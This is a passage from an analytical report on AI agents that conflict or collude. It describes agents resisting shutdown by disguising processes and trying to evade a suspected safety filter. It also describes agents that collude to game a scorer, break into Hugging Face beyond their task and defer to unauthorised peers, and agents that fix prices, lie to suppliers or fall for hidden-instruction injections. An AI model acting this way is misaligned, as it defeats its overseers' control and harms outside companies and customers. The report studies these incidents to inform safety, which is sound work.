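Anthropic wrote that behaviour it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but did not say what it was. The most likely candidate appears in the system card, which came out two months earlier and also uses the phrase "multiagent turf wars". Anthropic has not confirmed the connection.

According to the system card, several Mythos 5 agents were working on mathematics problems. Because of a fault in the software that ran them, some started in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many agents shut down others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves by disguising their programs' names, launching decoys and running scripts that stopped duplicates. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them because of certain keywords, so they tried to disguise their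 vocabulary.

Nobody had given these agents opposed goals. One agent's correct answer did not make another's wrong, and they could all have finished if they had had separate directories and enough capacity. The incident partly answers the objection that the August experiment was artificial, since similar behaviour had already arisen by accident. It also makes the 98% truce rate less reassuring, because the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The agents that blamed a safety filter could not have made a truce, because they had not realised they had rivals.

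Anthropic found the incident through automated monitoring of most of its internal traffic, which includes both ordinary use and tests. It did not say whether the mathematics problems came from ordinary use or a test, so "real-world deployment" might refer to this incident or to one elsewhere, perhaps at a customer.

The system card reports only one such incident and groups it with behaviours seen in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). This low rate is weak evidence about p, because most completions presumably came from agents that shared nothing with a rival. If one completion in 100,000 came from agents that had accidentally ended up in the same directory, and all of those agents fought, the overall rate would still be only 0.001%. A useful rate would cover only occasions when agents shared a workspace or a limited resource.

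The incident also modestly supports the under-reporting explanation. Anthropic saw it because an automated system was reading the agents' outputs and reasoning. A company that recorded only whether each job finished might have restarted the crashed programs without learning why they crashed.

### Competition for a shared queue

The mathematics agents competed partly for a limited number of requests. Anthropic studied a purer case of scarcity in another experiment, where agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

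Unlike the three agents with the backend, these agents did not have instructions that contradicted one another. Their interests were opposed only because one agent's job could take the slot another needed. A simple model shows how this alone can produce a flood.

Suppose the queue has C slots and each agent's share of them equals its share of all requests. A completed job is worth v to the agent that submitted it, and each request costs k. An agent that sends x requests while the others send Y in total gains

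Cv × x/(x + Y) − kx.

It does best by sending more requests until the value of one more equals its cost, which happens when CvY/(x + Y)² = k. If all n agents follow this rule, Y is (n − 1)x, and together they send

Cv(n − 1)/(nk) requests.

The total number of requests grows without limit as the cost of each request falls. If a request costs one ten-thousandth of what a job is worth, ten agents together send 9,000 requests per slot. A single owner that valued every job equally would send one request per slot and complete just as many jobs. Anthropic's queue may have allocated slots differently, so the model illustrates the incentive rather than reproducing the experiment.

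Anthropic emphasises a different cause, the tendency of a model's copies to make the same choice. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their separate code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. If one agent decides to flood a queue, its copies will probably decide the same.

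These two causes suggest different remedies. If the agents all want to complete as many jobs as possible as a group and have simply chosen the same bad tactic, the flood is miscoordination, and an agreed schedule should end it. If each agent values only its own jobs, the flood is conflict, and an agent may gain by breaking the schedule. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success depends on the agents' instructions, their motives and the model's willingness to collaborate. Scoring every agent on the total number of jobs the group completes would help distinguish the two causes. If the flood continued, private incentives could not be the main cause.

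A person might flood a queue too, but would get tired or feel embarrassed. Software may have almost no reason not to send another million requests unless the owner limits them or charges for them. The owner could, for example, give each agent a fixed number of slots.

### How often companies create these conditions

There is no public count of how often ordinary companies give their agents incompatible instructions. The experiments suggest looking for cases where agents can change or use up the same thing, their tasks cannot all succeed, and they have no shared orchestrator to notice the problem. To commit serious sabotage, an agent also needs permission to undo or block another agent's work. The examples below are invented but involve ordinary tasks.

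| Shared resource | Two tasks that clash | How one agent could obstruct the other |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Remove an old feature; keep it working for one customer | Reverse the other's changes |
| Calendar | Book the only large room for each of two teams on Monday | Reserve every free slot in advance |
| Document | Cut a report to two pages; add a full legal explanation | Overwrite the other's text |
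| Computing capacity | Finish each of two large jobs by morning | Flood the queue or stop the other's job |

The damage that conflicting agents can do depends on their permissions. A calendar assistant that can only send invitations is a nuisance at worst, whereas a coding agent with full control of a live server can take an application offline. Many software teams also keep each agent's work on a separate branch and review it before merging, so a possible conflict ends in a rejected change. The three agents in Anthropic's experiment had much more freedom than this workflow allows.

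Some of the conditions for incompatible instructions already exist. Reid and colleagues found that coding assistants, research agents and personal assistants that help with scheduling are common inside organisations. Suppliers are also building agents into everyday office software, so people with no technical training can use them. An employee who asks such an agent to tidy a shared folder may not know that a colleague's agent is working from the same files.

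The number of possible clashes grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents that use the same resource form 45 pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. If one pair in a thousand has incompatible tasks, ten agents would have about 0.05 clashing pairs on average, and 100 agents would have about five. Real companies divide their files among teams, so most pairs never use the same files. But giving every agent access to one large codebase removes much of this protection.

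Survey evidence on permissions is thin and second-hand. Hyrax cites a July 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat, in which 65% of enterprises limited agents' permissions while they ran but only 18% isolated their highest-risk agents. Among the 53 enterprises that limited permissions without isolating agents, 58% had experienced an incident or a near miss. These figures suggest that many companies leave risky agents in shared environments, but they don't measure conflict, because the incidents could have involved just one agent. Hyrax also has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious.

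Clashes may also become more likely if developers train agents to pursue their tasks more aggressively. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that overeager agents could clash over increasingly subtle mistakes, even when they are supposed to cooperate. The mathematics incident, where the mistake was a shared directory, fits this argument well. The evidence from newer models is mixed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal somewhat more often than Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce in the later experiment.

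Anderson also warns about training in which several agents work on one task but each earns a reward for its own contribution. Such agents could learn to exaggerate their work, or to hide it so that others can't take the credit. Groves described the same problem among divisional managers. A company might give such agents the same instruction and still find them competing, because they had learned to compete during training.

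## OpenAI's test agents that coordinated without permission

The agents that fought over Anthropic's server had incompatible instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents with compatible instructions, and many of them colluded. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into some of its internal systems.

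*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their text. They had too much material to read themselves, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors in this analysis and expect that others remain.

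### One obstacle for many agents

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions prohibited any other method, and nobody had asked the agents to help each other.

Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

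One agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Other agents found it and replied, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there within three hours.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. All the agents now needed a way to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how that program worked.

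Each agent had its own score, so one agent's success didn't lower another's. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding a trick that works for everyone. If 100 agents search independently and share what they find, each agent's chance of getting a trick rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent only has to send a message to share a trick. In a price-fixing cartel, by contrast, each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others.

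Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, even though each agent could have let the others do the work. They had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and nobody checked the labels carefully.

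The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, and the attack gained them nothing.

This was collusion in both senses, because the agents harmed another company and did something their principal did not want. OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking ability, but the agents were trying to get a passing score any way they could.

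### How some agents came to direct others

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined the board. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent the newcomer its notes so it could take over the research. The newcomer decided to delegate and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

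This agent acted much like an orchestrator, although OpenAI had not appointed one. But it never had full control. Most assignments came from other agents, and different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. When one shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, an agent with a backup hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write there. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead.

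Some agents got in each other's way. One complained that another agent's programs were blocking a queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause them. This resembles the flooded queue in Anthropic's experiment, but these agents were working on a common project, so most such clashes look more like miscoordination than conflict.

Agents sometimes deferred to each other on matters much more serious than scheduling. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising that its instructions did not allow this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, although the sender had no authority to give it.

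### Sacrifice and refusal

Some of the group's experiments were likely to crash the agent that tried them or ruin its chance of passing. The main coordinator often appointed recruiters, which looked for volunteers with little budget left. Some of these volunteers had already seen a calculated flag and believed the scorer would fail them for it.

Such an agent has little to lose. Suppose its own chance of passing is 2%, and its experiment would raise the chances of 500 other agents by one percentage point each, for an expected five extra passes. The agent should volunteer if it values another agent's pass more than 0.4% as much as its own, so even a slight inclination to help can produce what looks like great loyalty.

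Recruiters also applied pressure. When one agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours, another told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent seems to have given in, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment. Other agents were less willing, including the one that had invented one kind of risky experiment. It cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

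Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused entirely, and OpenAI quotes others that withdrew. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that vetoed the email had also found the login details used in the attack, so it apparently objected to that tactic but not to the larger plan.

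No agent is known to have alerted a human. An AI search of about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and thought, found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and one noted that it had no user to tell. Others treated the message board as the authority and reported problems there.

### Whether training taught agents to defer

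OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents, which communicate through an official tool. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it believes the unauthorised communication began when models generalised from this training. It reviewed one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training also reinforced the behaviour.

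Subagent training might explain why the agents talked to each other, but not necessarily why they obeyed each other. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes it also played an important role in making agents defer. In its own accounts, OpenAI links the training only to communication, and notes separately that agents did not consistently distrust goals that others passed along. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration could explain why agents accepted each other's assignments, but this question was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

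The agents may also have learned the habit more directly. OpenAI trained the main model when agents had already built an earlier message board, so the model may have learned that other agents' notes were useful. Training two models that differed only in whether they had practised as subagents would help separate these explanations. Anderson would find subagent training a less worrying cause than a general strategy that models pick up while learning to solve hard tasks.

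The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a smaller case involving a model from another developer. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and followed.

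The problem is therefore not unique to OpenAI's models. But Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, so that training could still be a cause. The two tests also had other things in common. AISI had switched off some safety filters, and faulty instructions made the challenge look unsolvable in a number of runs, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it.

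### Why one owner made collusion easier

OpenAI's agents could collude partly because they had so much in common. They used the same company service, which gave them a place to leave messages. They also faced the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one would probably work for all. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the sender and reader were copies of one model doing similar tasks.

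These conditions also leave agents with little reason to fight. A company that gives its agents the same model, tools and measure of success may prevent most conflict while making it easier for them to deceive the company together. In this case the agents' interests were opposed to OpenAI's, and this kind of collusion requires no contact with another owner's agents. If it is rare in ordinary pipelines, the exposure explanation can't account for that, and there must be another reason, such as easier tasks or tighter permissions.

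Agents don't strictly need a common owner to coordinate, either. Suppose many sellers use the same model to list goods on a marketplace, and its fraud filter keeps rejecting their listings. Their agents would have a similar reason to share ways around the filter, even though the sellers compete for customers. They would still need somewhere to exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did within OpenAI's infrastructure.

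All of this happened in tests whose conditions differed from those of OpenAI's products. OpenAI had disabled safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the main model was a research prototype that it never planned to release. Many agents ran for several days, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. That figure covers only break-ins, so milder forms of collusion might not fall as much. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public can use, but without its usual safeguards.

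The incident is strong evidence that agents with the same owner can collude on a large scale, but it can't show how often they do so in ordinary use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

### Why this case could be reconstructed

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part. A victim can detect an intrusion from its own records but would have trouble discovering that 1,200 agents had been assigning each other work on another company's servers. OpenAI held the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning, and gave Wijk and colleagues a large share of them.

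Incomplete records can mislead investigators even when they all come from one company. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. They thought "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in messages, was a stage of some project. After OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set, they learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually the main coordinator's. With the larger set, they could identify the probable author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages.

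If the agents had belonged to hundreds of companies, investigators would have needed records from all of them. If each company independently had a 50% chance of agreeing to share its records, investigators would get both sides of an exchange between two companies' agents only a quarter of the time. Single-owner systems may therefore be overrepresented in publicly documented collusion, even if collusion between different owners' agents is just as common.

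OpenAI held the records but did not understand them in time. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found the board again and decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after an outage in early July, which erased the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

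The earlier activity became public even later. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI first explained how the activity began in May when it spoke at a security conference in August, after the attack on Hugging Face had become news. This supports the under-reporting explanation, because some OpenAI staff had known about the coordination for more than two months. If the agents had never attacked another company, OpenAI might have had little reason to make the coordination public.

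## Experimental markets where agents trade for different people

The agents that fought over Anthropic's server and those that colluded in OpenAI's tests in each case worked for a single company. Agents that buy and sell for different people have partly opposed interests. Researchers have built several markets with such agents and recorded what the agents did, which lets them find failures that ordinary traders could not see.

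### An office market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, each with a $100 budget. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each person's own Claude agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to swap the goods.

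At the same time, Anthropic ran three other copies of the market with the same people, but only for research. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned about this only after filling in a survey. This design let Anthropic compare how the same person did with a strong agent and a weak one.

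One of the goods was a broken folding bike. The buyer's agent had advertised for any kind of bike and said it could spend up to $100. An Opus agent selling the bike asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55 because the bike needed repairs, and they settled on $65. In another market, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The weaker agent cost the seller $27 and saved the buyer $27. The bike sold both times, so bargaining did not fail, and nobody fought or colluded. Both sides presumably gained from the sale, but the bargain was unequal because the seller got much less than a better agent would have obtained.

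The opening price may explain some of the gap. When an Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, several interested agents bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and agreed to $35 after a buyer negotiated.

The average differences were smaller than in these two examples. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. Having Opus instead of Haiku as the seller raised the price by $2.68, and having Opus as the buyer lowered it by $2.45. Each effect was about a fifth of the median price of $12. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the effects nearly cancel, raising the price by about 23 cents. People with stronger agents therefore benefited mainly at the expense of people with weaker ones.

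Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference for the same item, so part of it probably reflects differences in the goods sold.

People completed about two more deals when they had Opus than when they had Haiku, but the deals that Haiku agents lost probably went to somebody else rather than never happening. The four markets produced 782 deals. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 of them, so the other three averaged about 199. Unless the second all-Opus market was much busier than the first, the markets with Haiku agents had at least as many deals as the first all-Opus market.

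### Whether people noticed a weak negotiator

Before revealing which of the four markets was real, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in each and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

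These findings are weaker than they look. With 28 people, the difference would pass the usual test of significance only if at least 20 preferred Opus. If the true share is 17 in 28, only about one in six surveys of this size would get that result. The average fairness rating could also obscure a real loss. If the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, a weak agent that sells too cheaply and pays too much will push the ratings in opposite directions, and the average will stay near 4.

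But participants could notice a bad deal more easily in this survey than in ordinary life, because they could compare four versions of the same week. Outside the experiment, the bike's owner would have seen only a sale at $38. Unlike a new phone, a second-hand bike with a faulty latch has no standard price to check against. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for an agent like this.

An agent made an obvious mistake when it bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. The mistake did not depend on the seller's interests, and it would have been just as annoying if a single agent had ordered the snowboard from a shop.

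The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and some asked their agents to be nice. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. The experiment is good evidence that agents can trade for different people without trouble when little is at stake, but weaker evidence about agents trading for rival companies.

### Too many choices, and sellers that cheat

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, tested a much larger market with invented customers and businesses. In the main version, 100 agents acted for customers looking for Mexican food or a building contractor, and 300 acted for businesses. A customer's agent could search the listings and message any business it found. The business's agent could answer questions or make a priced offer, and the customer's agent then chose which offer to pay for.

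The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus its price. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement, and the full value was twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants live music with a meal that costs $11 on average, so the meal is worth $22 if the restaurant has live music. The customer gains $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant with live music, but loses $9 by paying $9 at one without it.

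When the market gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary text search, the leading models still did better than a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business that sold the right items, apparently helped by asking businesses questions.

Longer lists of search results made the agents do worse. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not lead to better choices.

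One likely reason is that the agents usually took the first offer. Depending on the model, they chose the first of three offers in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first usually gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This is harmless if the offers are equally good, but it rewards businesses for replying faster instead of charging less. A business with a better offer may lose the sale because its agent replied a few seconds later, and neither the business nor the customer will know that they missed a good deal.

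Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives. An agent buying office supplies from another department of its own company could also make mistakes with a long list. So although the agents had different principals, most of these losses are not evidence that opposed interests make agents fail.

Manipulation does depend on opposed interests, since a business has a reason to mislead customers only if it wants a sale that they would otherwise refuse. The researchers added five kinds of manipulation to business descriptions and compared them with an honest version:

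- false awards and certificates;
- invented reviews and popularity claims;
- warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants;
- a hidden instruction telling agents to choose this business;
- a fake emergency message telling agents to avoid its competitors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, though the fake emergency sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Another open model, Qwen3-14B, often failed before manipulation could matter, for example by stopping without paying or by buying too much.

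Developers have since replaced all the leading models in this study, so its failure rates are out of date. The range of those rates is still informative, because a customer with a weak agent could lose every payment to a trick that would not affect a customer with a strong agent.

### Sellers that stop competing

The office market and the restaurant market mainly tested agents buying from and selling to each other. Agents on the same side of a market can also cooperate against the other side. Anthropic tested this with three to eight agents selling the same product in repeated rounds, which economists call a Bertrand pricing game. All the agents paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit.

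In the textbook version, customers always choose the cheapest seller. If there is only one round, any price above cost gives a rival a reason to charge slightly less, so competition drives the price down to about 10. Repeated rounds change the incentives. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of 1 per round at an agreed price, and each seller values profit in the next round at d times as much as profit now. Keeping to the agreement is worth

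(1/n) × (1 + d + d² + …) = 1/(n(1 − d)).

A seller that charges slightly less than the agreed price takes nearly the whole profit of 1 this round, but earns nothing afterwards if the others respond with a price war. Keeping to the agreement is at least as profitable if d is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Selfish agents can therefore have good reason to collude, as long as the game has no known last round.

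Anthropic's agents colluded when they had a private channel. In the first round, one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they read each other's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny.

Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely, but that price would be close to 10. Anthropic calls the matching prices collusion but doesn't say how far above 10 they were. It blames the agents' similarity, as it does for the flooded queue. That similarity could make collusion easier for rival companies that use the same model.

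### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, found similar behaviour in a more detailed simulation called Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Its tasks include buying stock by email and setting prices. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can message each other.

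According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival to charge $3 for bottled water and raised the price of Kit Kats by 75% when a rival ran out. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined a price agreement, raised its main drink prices by about 34%, and often threatened price wars against agents that charged less than the agreed price.

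*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports five Arena runs with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 still finished last, so its cartels did not make up for its weaknesses elsewhere. The paper also describes 24 runs of other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so it is uncertain which model forms cartels more often, but both clearly did it often.

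Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, almost always made a truce in the fights over Anthropic's server. The two models are not identical, but a willingness to make peace with rivals might explain both results. Ending the fights over the server helps Anthropic, but ending a price war makes customers pay more. Both results are consistent with accommodating agents fighting less but colluding more.

Agents can also break their price agreements. In TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Andon Labs reports that Opus 5 broke 11 price agreements it had proposed or joined, counted over all its runs. A GPT agent broke two and a Kimi agent broke one. Breaking these agreements was dishonest, but it may have helped customers by lowering prices.

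#### The training explanation

In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents unexpectedly contributed to the model's dishonest behaviour. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, which then negotiated worse and fell for more scams.

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent more than $9,000 on a worthless upgrade that a supplier called a membership. Opus 4.7 also negotiated prices with honest suppliers that were about half what Opus 4.8 accepted. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 ended the simulated year with an average of $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937.

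The change in training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs suspects that this made the newer model forget earlier information more often. At the next setting down, the balances were much closer, at $5,787 and $7,971.

The explanation also accounts for lying better than it accounts for collusion. According to Anthropic's system card, Andon Labs found no clear cases of the worrying behaviour seen in earlier models, but Andon Labs reported the same day that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. An agent can be honest with its suppliers and still collude with its competitors, and a cartel works better if its members keep their promises.

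Training an agent to protect its owner in a hostile market may teach it to deceive others, but without that training it may be easy to cheat. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was working on training that would improve business skills without teaching deception. When Andon Labs tested Fable 5 the following month, the model lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote.

### How much the instruction to make money matters

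Andon Labs told its agents to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance after a year. That is more extreme than what most companies would tell an agent, and the agents could easily have taken it to mean that ordinary rules did not apply. The models also often recognised that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.8 considered whether price-fixing might get it reported, noted that the simulation did not explicitly forbid it, and went ahead.

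The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same instruction behaved differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel in the runs with Fable 5. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude on ethical grounds, while Opus 4.8 seemed to refuse mainly when it expected to be punished. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later proposed it as a way to stabilise the market.

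Agents can also collude without a hint that collusion is an option. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which every model tested used a message channel to form cartels, although nothing in the instructions suggested it. But instructions that don't mention collusion may still give agents a reason to collude. A better test would be to run the Arena again with agents told to make a profit within the law, and then with agents told only to run the business well.

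Project Deal had no general instruction to maximise profit, and Anthropic does not report any cartels there. This seems to support the view that the instruction matters, but the variety of goods could also explain the result. Sellers gain from fixing prices when they offer similar things, and in Project Deal only one person was selling a folding bike, for example.

The wording of the instructions had little effect on bargaining in Project Deal. Items from people who had asked for aggressive negotiation sold for about $6 more, but those people had set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, aggressive instructions did not significantly raise sellers' prices, and they did not lower buyers' prices either. Anthropic notes some tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompts affected how well their agents did.

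Agents probably seek higher prices because they are instructed to make money, while training has more influence on what they will do to get those prices. Ordinary safety tests may miss the combined effect of instructions and training. Anthropic rated Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit, but it broke the most truces in the Arena.

These experiments support the exposure explanation's prediction that agents with opposed interests will often fail when they meet, at least if p includes collusion among competing sellers. But they don't measure p for deployed agents. A procurement agent with a spending limit, a narrow task and a human who approves contracts has fewer chances to form a cartel than a vending-machine agent that can email all its rivals for a simulated year.

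### Which failures would lead to a complaint

The failures in these markets would leave very different traces if they happened in ordinary business. The last column is a judgement about what would happen outside the laboratory.

| Failure | Example | Who loses | Likelihood of a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal bargain | A bike sells for $38 instead of $65 | The seller | Very low, because the seller never sees the higher price |
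| Manipulation | A restaurant falsely warns of food poisoning at its rivals | Customers and the rivals | High if a rival reads the listing, lower if the text is hidden |
| Explicit collusion | Sellers agree on minimum prices by message | Customers | Low, unless an agent or its owner reports the messages |
| Silent collusion | Sellers match prices on a public board | Customers | Very low, because the prices look normal |
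| Missed deal | An agent ignores a better offer that arrives late | The customer and the late seller | Very low, because neither side knows what it missed |

Manipulation is the most likely of these to cause a public dispute, but people might not describe it as a conflict between agents. A company whose agent paid $9,000 for a worthless membership would probably report fraud. A customer whose agent bought dinner at a restaurant without the live music they wanted would complain to the restaurant or to the maker of their agent. Both complaints could be accurate without mentioning that an agent was on the other side.

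In the Arena, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic. Real customers know when a machine has kept their money, so they would complain about missing refunds much sooner than about a cartel that added 50 cents to the price of water.

A message agreeing on minimum prices would be excellent evidence of explicit collusion, but customers can't read it, and the sellers who can read it benefit from the agreement. GPT-5.5 turned down invitations to make such agreements, but customers still wouldn't know that anyone had made the invitations. If the agents coordinate only by watching each other's public prices, there may be no message to find.

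Better logs would help much less in detecting unequal bargains. Even a complete record of the market in which the bike sold for $38 would show only a polite negotiation and a willing seller. Anthropic could measure the seller's loss because it had run the same market again with a different model.

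## Agents of different owners in shared online spaces

When an agent sells a bike, what its owner gets depends on the buyer. Agents of different owners also meet where they have nothing to trade, such as on chat servers and message boards. Their behavior there helps show whether having different owners is enough to cause conflict between agents, or whether the agents must also need something from each other.

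### Six agents that anyone could message

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which 20 AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. OpenClaw connects the model to chat apps and software tools, and keeps the assistant's personality, instructions and memories in text files that the assistant can edit. By default, it also prompts the assistant every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing.

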